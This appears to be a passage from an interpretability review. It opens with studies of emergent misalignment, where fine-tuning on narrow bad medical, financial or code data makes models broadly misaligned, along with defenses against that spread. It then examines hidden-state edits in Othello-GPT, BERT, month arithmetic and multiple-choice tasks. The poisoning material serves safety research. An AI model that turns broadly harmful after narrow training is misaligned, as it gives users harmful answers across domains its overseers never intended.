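Nadaf's experiment provides the best evidence because Nadaf looked for the variable before any harmful training. Nadaf gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct identical responses, each preceded by a description of the speaker as either reckless or cautious. The differences between the resulting hidden states are natural changes, and the differences from four unrelated domains lay largely in the same few directions. Nadaf then removed these directions from the hidden states throughout fine-tuning. Broad misalignment fell from 27.7% to 0%, whereas removing the same number of random directions left it at 27.5%. Adding the directions to the original model produced misalignment in up to 45.4% of answers.

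This strongly supports a shared variable in that model, but the intervention wasn't specific either, because removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour. When Nadaf removed them only after fine-tuning, misalignment fell by just 36%, so a trained model may also produce misalignment through other mechanisms.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that the spread is ordinary generalisation and can be predicted from the original model. They measured the cosine distance between the hidden state of each of 822 prompts and the average for the training prompts. The fine-tuned model's answers tended to be less harmful for prompts that were further away. The mean rank correlation was −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning. Li and colleagues averaged the scores in groups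 of up to 20 and chose the best layer for each model, so these figures overstate how strong the relationship is for single prompts.

Distance alone doesn't rule out a shared variable, since training might affect that variable more on familiar prompts. The misalignment directions didn't always transfer, which is a more serious problem. In Olmo-3.1-32B, the mean cosine between directions was 0.77 for medical and financial advice, but −0.04 for medical advice and insecure code. Removing the medical model's own direction lowered its misalignment rate from 4.48% to 1.30%, while removing the insecure-code model's direction raised it to 15.28%. The format of the data also matters, since the misalignment rate fell by 52.5% on average when Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code or code as advice.

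Li and colleagues also reject the idea that fine-tuning gives the model a general evil persona, because models told to act evil showed no overall relationship between distance and harmfulness. But the correlation, which averaged −0.08, ranged from −0.66 in Olmo to +0.69 in Gemma. The failure to transfer is better evidence against a single direction for misalignment, though it doesn't directly contradict Nadaf, who studied a different model and found the directions by describing the speaker instead of by fine-tuning.

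### Or was the target incomplete?

On another reading, the broad solution reveals little about structure because the researcher specified only half of the target. Someone who wants a model that gives bad advice *only* about medicine wants bad medical answers and unchanged answers to everything else. Training on medical examples imposes only the first requirement. The general solution fully meets that requirement, so it isn't a failed attempt at the narrow one.

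*Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (Clarke, Dubiński et al., 2026) proposes a regression model in which the same thing can happen. If two features always occur together in the data, regularisation can attribute a trait to the broader one until contrasting examples separate them. In the example with two weights, adding ordinary questions with good answers would require 2a to be 0, which leaves only the narrow solution, (0, 1).

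*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) shows that a little contrasting data can keep misalignment mostly within the trained domain. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on bad medical advice and mixed in 5% harmless examples, chosen because misaligned models predicted them much worse than an aligned model did. Misaligned answers to general questions fell from 19.75% to 1.48%, while misaligned medical answers stayed at about 52%. Randomly chosen examples lowered the general rate to 4.42%. These are single runs, and it isn't clear why so little data worked when much heavier mixing had failed for Soligo and colleagues. The two groups used different models, medical datasets and harmless examples.

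Kaczér and colleagues also tried a KL penalty, which lowered the general rate to 1.58% but also reduced misaligned medical answers to 35.77%. They computed the penalty on the harmful training examples themselves, so it opposed the behaviour the model was supposed to learn. Soligo and colleagues applied their penalty to other domains, so it didn't have this drawback.

Changing how the model learns, without changing the target, seems less effective. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried 29 learning-rate schedules on one model and one dataset. None made the model meaningfully less misaligned elsewhere while fitting the narrow data equally well.

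The two readings are compatible. An incomplete target allows a broad solution, and a shared variable could explain why the broad solution is short. But a short solution isn't enough to show that the variable exists, because in the example with two weights, any feature that is active on every question gives the same result. Evidence for the variable has to come from interventions such as Nadaf's.

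### Small and specific

An edit is small if it scores low on some measure of change, and specific if it changes the intended behaviour and leaves others alone. The general solution has a smaller parameter norm than the narrow one, but its predictions differ about twice as much from the original model's, measured by KL divergence. This holds even on medical questions, where the penalty did not apply.

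Measuring KL divergence on a few unrelated prompts doesn't guarantee specificity either. With a weaker penalty, Soligo and colleagues trained models that appeared narrow because they gave no misaligned answers to the general questions. Scaling up the learned change made these models broadly misaligned, so they had learned the general direction, but too weakly for it to show. With a stronger penalty, scaling up the change did not have this effect.

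Surface features of the data can also make a change look more specific than it is. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on risky financial advice and then on safe advice. About 40 safe examples seemed to realign it, and further training on risky advice no longer made it misaligned. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Once Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, the rapid realignment largely disappeared, and risky advice could make the model misaligned again.

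## When has a small edit picked out a variable that the network uses?

Misleading edits usually arise when a researcher searches for a change that produces a particular output, then treats that output as evidence. A few studies avoid this by testing the edit on something it was not fitted to. For example, researchers may choose an edit because it changes what a probe reads from the hidden state, then check whether the network's outputs change as the new reading implies. The best evidence that an edit can change a variable the network uses comes from these studies.

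### Flipping a disc on a board the network never saw

In the board game Othello, one player places black discs and the other places white. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an 8-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The training data contained only the names of the squares played, not the board or the rules. In new games, the network's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time. Memorisation can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when they removed all games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves from the training data.

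Li and colleagues suspected that the network works out the position of the discs from the list of moves. A probe (itself a small neural network) could read from the hidden states whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate as low as 1.7%. On an untrained network, the error rate was about 26%. To find out whether Othello-GPT uses this information, they changed the hidden state x at the latest move by gradient descent,

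x ← x − α × (gradient of the probe's loss on the altered board),

so that the probe would read a board with one disc flipped.

The rules of Othello determine exactly how the legal moves should change when a disc changes color. Suppose it is Black's turn and a row contains an empty square, a white disc and a black disc, in that order. Black can play on the empty square. If we turn the white disc black, this row no longer makes that move legal. The change can also make a new move legal if the disc's column contains an empty square, another white disc and then the disc we changed.

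Li and colleagues compared the network's top N moves with the N moves that were legal on the altered board, and counted each illegal move included and each legal move left out as an error. The edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. Errors come in pairs, since each illegal move in the top N displaces a legal one, so an average of 0.12 means the network got the whole set of moves right on at least 94% of the boards.

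This is much stronger evidence than a change to one target token. Suppose there are eight legal moves before the flip and eight after, with one lost and one gained. An edit that only raised the new move's score would push one of the old moves out of the top eight. If the old moves had similar scores, that move would be the one that became illegal only about one time in eight. The search also used only the probe's reading of the board, not the legal moves, so the connection between the two had to come from the network.

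In a second test, no legal game could reach the altered boards. The average number of errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06, so the whole set of predicted moves was right on at least 97% of these boards. The network can't have learned which moves are legal on such a board by seeing games that led to it. The later layers processed the edited states correctly even though those states were deliberately off-distribution.

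The edit wasn't especially small. Li and colleagues got the best results by editing the state at layer 4 and again at every later layer. In one example, the layer after the first edited one restored the disc's original colour, presumably because the hidden states at earlier moves still encoded the original game. For this reason, they expected a smaller edit, to a single layer, to be ineffective, even though the variable is real.

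### "Mine" and "yours" instead of black and white

Simple linear probes did badly in the original study, with error rates above 20%, so Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board non-linearly. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the probes did badly because of the choice of variable. A linear probe that classified each square as black, white or empty was 75% accurate, but one that classified it as "mine", "yours" or "empty" was 99.6% accurate. "Mine" refers to the player whose turn it is, so a black disc is "mine" on Black's turns and "yours" on White's. If the network stores whose disc it is, no single direction can stand for black, because the direction would have to reverse after every move.

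With the right variable, the edit became a single vector addition,

x ← x + α v,

where v is the probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" at the chosen square. Nanda and colleagues made this addition at every layer.

| Average errors | No edit | Gradient descent | Vector addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipping a disc | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Removing a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

For flipped discs, the two edits work almost equally well, although one comes from a probe for colours and the other from a probe for ownership. On any given turn, turning a white disc black is the same as turning "yours" into "mine" or the reverse, so we can't tell which description the network uses, even from a whole pattern of correct moves. The vector addition is more informative because the same vector has to work for both players. The attention heads are also evidence for "mine" and "yours", since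 some attend only to the current player's moves and others only to the opponent's.

The network seems to rely on more than the board. In the second half of a game, the correct moves often appeared at an earlier layer than the one where the probe could first read the whole board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network has simpler ways to find legal moves when few squares are empty. But their edits left an average of only 0.11 errors across 1,000 late positions, so the network still used the board late in the game.

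They also found a direction for discs that the latest move had flipped. Subtracting it lowered the average number of errors from 1.69 to 0.49. The effect is clear, but much less complete than that of editing the board directly.

### Predictions from grammar

Natural language has less exact rules than Othello, but we can sometimes use grammar to make definite predictions. In "The skater that the officers love is happy", the verb "is" agrees with "skater" because the verb is outside the relative clause "that the officers love". If a network wrongly represented the verb's position as inside the clause, it should tend to predict "are", to agree with "officers".

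Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, tested this on six sizes of BERT, which predicts a missing word from the words on both sides. Their method, AlterRep, first finds eight perpendicular directions that separate words inside relative clauses from words outside. For this step they used sentences with only past-tense verbs, which have the same form in the singular and plural, so that the directions wouldn't simply encode the verb's number.

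Let wᵢ be these directions, with length 1 and pointing towards "inside", and let h₀ be the part of the hidden state perpendicular to all of them. The two edited states are

h⁺ = h₀ + α Σ |wᵢ · h| wᵢ (inside)

h⁻ = h₀ − α Σ |wᵢ · h| wᵢ (outside).

Ravfogel and colleagues call the change minimal because h₀ stays the same, but it is longer than necessary to change the component's sign. They used α = 4, which moves a component from −1 to +4, a distance of 5, when any distance greater than 1 would have made it positive. They report similar trends for other values of α.

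They made three predictions.

1. If the two nouns differ in number, h⁺ should make the wrong verb more probable and h⁻ should make it less probable.
2. If the nouns have the same number, or there is no relative clause, neither edit should matter.
3. If the network represents relative clauses as a general category, directions learned from one type of clause should work for other types.

In BERT-base, the wrong verb had a probability of 8% before the edit, and h⁺ raised it by up to 14 percentage points. The opposite edit, h⁻, lowered it by at most 2 points, which was within the margin of error, but the low starting probability left little room for improvement. In sentences that the model had originally got wrong, h⁻ lowered the probability by up to 16 points. This result needs some caution, since almost any disturbance might improve predictions on sentences chosen for the model's errors.

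The second prediction held, with no significant changes in the other sentences. An edit that pushed the model directly towards "is" or "are" should have affected those sentences too. The third prediction held in part, with smaller effects across clause types.

As a control, Ravfogel and colleagues repeated the edit using ten random sets of eight directions. In BERT-base, these random edits did not produce the predicted pattern. They match the original edit in dimension but may be smaller, because hidden states may have larger components along the relative-clause directions than along random ones. Random edits had larger effects in the smaller models, but the edit with h⁺ still had the predicted effect beyond those of the random edits in every model except the smallest, which has two layers.

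Even at its strongest, the edit gave the wrong verb a probability of only about 22%. The feature influences agreement, but either the eight directions capture only part of it or the model has other ways to find the subject. The effect appeared only in the middle layers, although probes could detect relative clauses at every layer.

### Which sum did the network compute?

An edit can also show which of two methods a network uses when both would give the same answer. Language models represent the months in a circle, so a model might work out what month comes six months after August by moving halfway round. Or it might number the months, add 6 and 8 to get 14, and then convert 14 to February. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama-3.1-8B uses the second method.

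They used DAS to find one subspace for the answer to questions about months and another for the sum in ordinary additions such as "6+8=". They then patched between the two kinds of prompt along both subspaces. When they patched the state from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February", about as often as it answers such questions correctly without an edit. When they patched from "six months after August" into an addition, the model tended to answer 14.

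In the second result, the patch never made a month more probable. If the model had already converted the sum to a month, we would expect the patch to produce "February" or perhaps 2. Sums of 3 and 15 both lead to March, but patching them into an addition gave different numbers. The patch produced the predicted sum in over 60% of cases, counting "echo" answers, in which the model adds 100 and answers 114.

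DAS can create effects of its own, but it is less likely to have done so here. Feucht and colleagues trained the subspaces on each task separately, so neither search rewarded a patch for turning a month into a number. The inserted values also came from real runs. When the model got a question about months wrong, the patch still revealed the right sum in 63% of cases. For example, the model could add 20 and 10 to get 30 but then fail to convert 30 to June.

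Patching the two inputs separately shows that other parts of the computation stay the same. For example, patching the month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" just before the MLP at layer 18 changes the answer to December, which is two months after October, so the offset of two is unchanged. These patches worked more than 95% of the time for months, weekdays and hours.

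Feucht and colleagues then found 28 neurons in that MLP, about 0.2% of the total, that write to the sum's subspace. Setting these to zero lowered accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while setting all the other neurons in the layer to zero lowered it only to 86%. Here a small set did help to locate the computation, because the researchers also zeroed the layer's other neurons.

They also changed the sum directly. The model represents it on several circles. On a circle with period 10, for example, 4 and 14 have the same angle. To make the model answer "June" instead of "July", they set the angles to those of 6 instead of 7. This worked only after they made the circles ten times their normal size. They suggest that these features alone may not fully override the rest of the computation.

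### Using the network's own answers as the target

DAS normally needs an algorithm that specifies what the network should output after each exchange. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026) replaces the algorithm with a list of possible answers and a rule for how an exchange should change them. The paper's method, PSI, measures everything else from the unedited network.

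In multiple-choice questions with four labelled options, the variable is the position of the right option, and an exchange should replace the base's position with the source's. Suppose the right option is second in the base, which labels its options X, C, P and A, and fourth in the source, which uses K, B, Q and D. After the exchange, the network should answer A, the label of the base's fourth option. A wasn't the answer to either question, so copying the source's letter, D, wouldn't count as a success.

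The target also includes the network's confidence. If the network gives the source's fourth option a probability of 80%, the edited run should give the base's fourth option the same probability. This removes the incentive to overshoot that Tanyel and Ayvaz found in DAS with cross-entropy.

On these questions, PSI reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 92% at the best layer of Gemma-2-2B. DAS reached 93%, and a random subspace of the same dimension reached 33%, no better than leaving the network unedited. Muratore and Mathis then changed the labels without retraining the subspace. With lowercase letters in both questions, the exchange worked every time. Patching from a question with digits as labels into one with the original capitals worked in 92% to 96% of cases. When the question being patched into had digits, the exchange worked less than half the time, although the model answers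 such questions well. They conclude that the subspace holds the position independently of the source's labels, but that the network also uses something else when the options have digits.

In another experiment, they trained PSI on science questions, including ones the model gets wrong. When the model's answer to the source question was wrong, the edited run gave the same wrong option in 85.9% of cases, compared with 72.1% for a subspace trained on the correct answers. An edit that reproduces the model's mistakes is better evidence about the variable the model uses than one that reproduces correct answers.

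Muratore and Mathis also trained an edit that needs no source. Given a requested answer, it computes how far to move the state within the subspace. The edited model gave the requested answer in 94.8% of new cases, compared with 34.2% for the same procedure in a random subspace. This result is less informative about the unedited network because training rewarded the edit for producing the requested answers.

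Muratore and Mathis kept these edits to an ordinary size by capping their length at the 95th percentile of the distance between two natural states. The cap is sensible but looser than it seems, because it uses the distance between whole states, while the edit moves only within a 16-dimensional subspace, where natural states are closer together.

The evidence is also weaker on other tasks. When the variable was the digit carried in an addition, only 63.7% of requests succeeded, even though there were just two possible answers. Another benchmark tests whether an edit can change one fact about a city, such as its continent, without changing its country or language. At the best layer of Gemma-2-2B, PSI scored 80% for continents, against 85% for DAS and 62% for a random subspace. Muratore and Mathis point out that a subspace that passes the exchange test need not be the only one that does, and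 might work through an unrelated pathway.

### Edits of equal length in different directions

A large enough edit in any direction might disturb a network, so it helps to compare edits of the same length. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* does this. The prompt contains ten labelled words, and the experimenters add a vector to the hidden state at one of them. The model has to identify that word or answer "none".

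Each vector represents a concept and is the model's hidden state for "Tell me about" followed by a word, minus the average state for many other words. The control was a random vector of the same length at the same layer.

| Correct position | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept vector | 48.3% | 71.6% | 84.2% |
| Random direction | 0.8% | 6.7% | 0.0% |

Edits in random directions didn't make the models name any position noticeably more often than they did without an edit, so the length of the edit alone doesn't explain the reports. Length may still matter, because the researchers chose the strength that worked best for concept vectors. The edits were three to six times as long as the hidden state they changed, so they were not small.

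The comparison also favours the concepts, because the researchers kept the 300 words whose vectors had worked best but didn't select among the random directions. Selection is unlikely to explain the gap in Gemma, however. The random directions' accuracy there rounds to 0.00% over 180,000 trials, so at most eight answers were correct. Each direction had 300 trials, so even the best one was right less than 3% of the time.

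The concepts that the models located accurately differed from the others mainly in how attention read them. In the heads that affect whether the model reports a position, the largest change to the keys was only 1.08 to 1.22 times as large for the accurately located concepts, but the projection of that change onto the query was 1.20 to 1.80 times as large.

None of this shows that a concept vector changes a variable the model ordinarily uses to answer such questions, since no ordinary prompt contains an injected vector. The evidence for a variable comes from a further experiment, which combined head outputs from two runs with the vector at different words. The first run supplied the outputs of the heads that affect *whether* the model reports a position, and the second supplied the outputs of the heads that affect *which* position it reports. The models named the word that had the vector in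 the second run in 38% to 40% of cases, and the word that had it in the first run in only 3% to 5%. The second group of heads therefore carries the position in a form that later layers use.

### What the cases have in common

In all six studies, the rules of a game, grammar, arithmetic, the network's own answers or the place of the injection determined the right result, not the experimenter's expectations. The table compares the studies on the other conditions that seem to matter.

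| | What had to change | What had to stay | Control | Source of the new value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Othello | Every move the disc affects | All other moves | No edit | A probe |
| Relative clauses | Verbs after several types of clause | Verbs the clause shouldn't affect | Random subspaces of equal dimension | The state's own value, flipped and enlarged |
| Months | Answers as months and as numbers | The offset, when the month changes | The layer's other neurons | Another run |
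| Multiple choice | Answers under several sets of labels | Other facts, in the test on cities | Random subspaces of equal dimension | Another run, or a trained edit |
| Introspection | The reported position | "None" when there was no edit | Random directions of equal length | A concept vector, enlarged |

Agreement with natural changes is the most important of these conditions. The MLP direction that Makelov and colleagues found in GPT-2 Small had a consistent effect on new names and sentences, but only a comparison with patching the whole MLP showed that it was misleading. The studies of months and multiple-choice questions meet this condition best, because their main tests insert values from real runs.

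The Othello edits don't use natural values, so they could be acting through a pathway that the network never otherwise uses. The pattern of moves makes this less likely. Such a pathway could easily raise the score of one move, but to produce the right set of moves for a thousand different boards, it would need to contain the rules of Othello, and nothing in training would have favored that.

Keeping edits short did not contribute to any of these results. None of the researchers looked for the shortest edit, and several lengthened their edits until they worked. Restricting edits to a few directions was more useful. In the multiple-choice experiments, copying the whole state from a question with letters into one with digits made the model answer with the source's *letter* in 44% of cases, so the whole state contains the letter as well as the position. When the source had lowercase letters and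 the base had capitals, patching only the learned subspace never produced the source's letter. The smaller edit was more informative because it copied only part of what the larger one copied and left out the letter.
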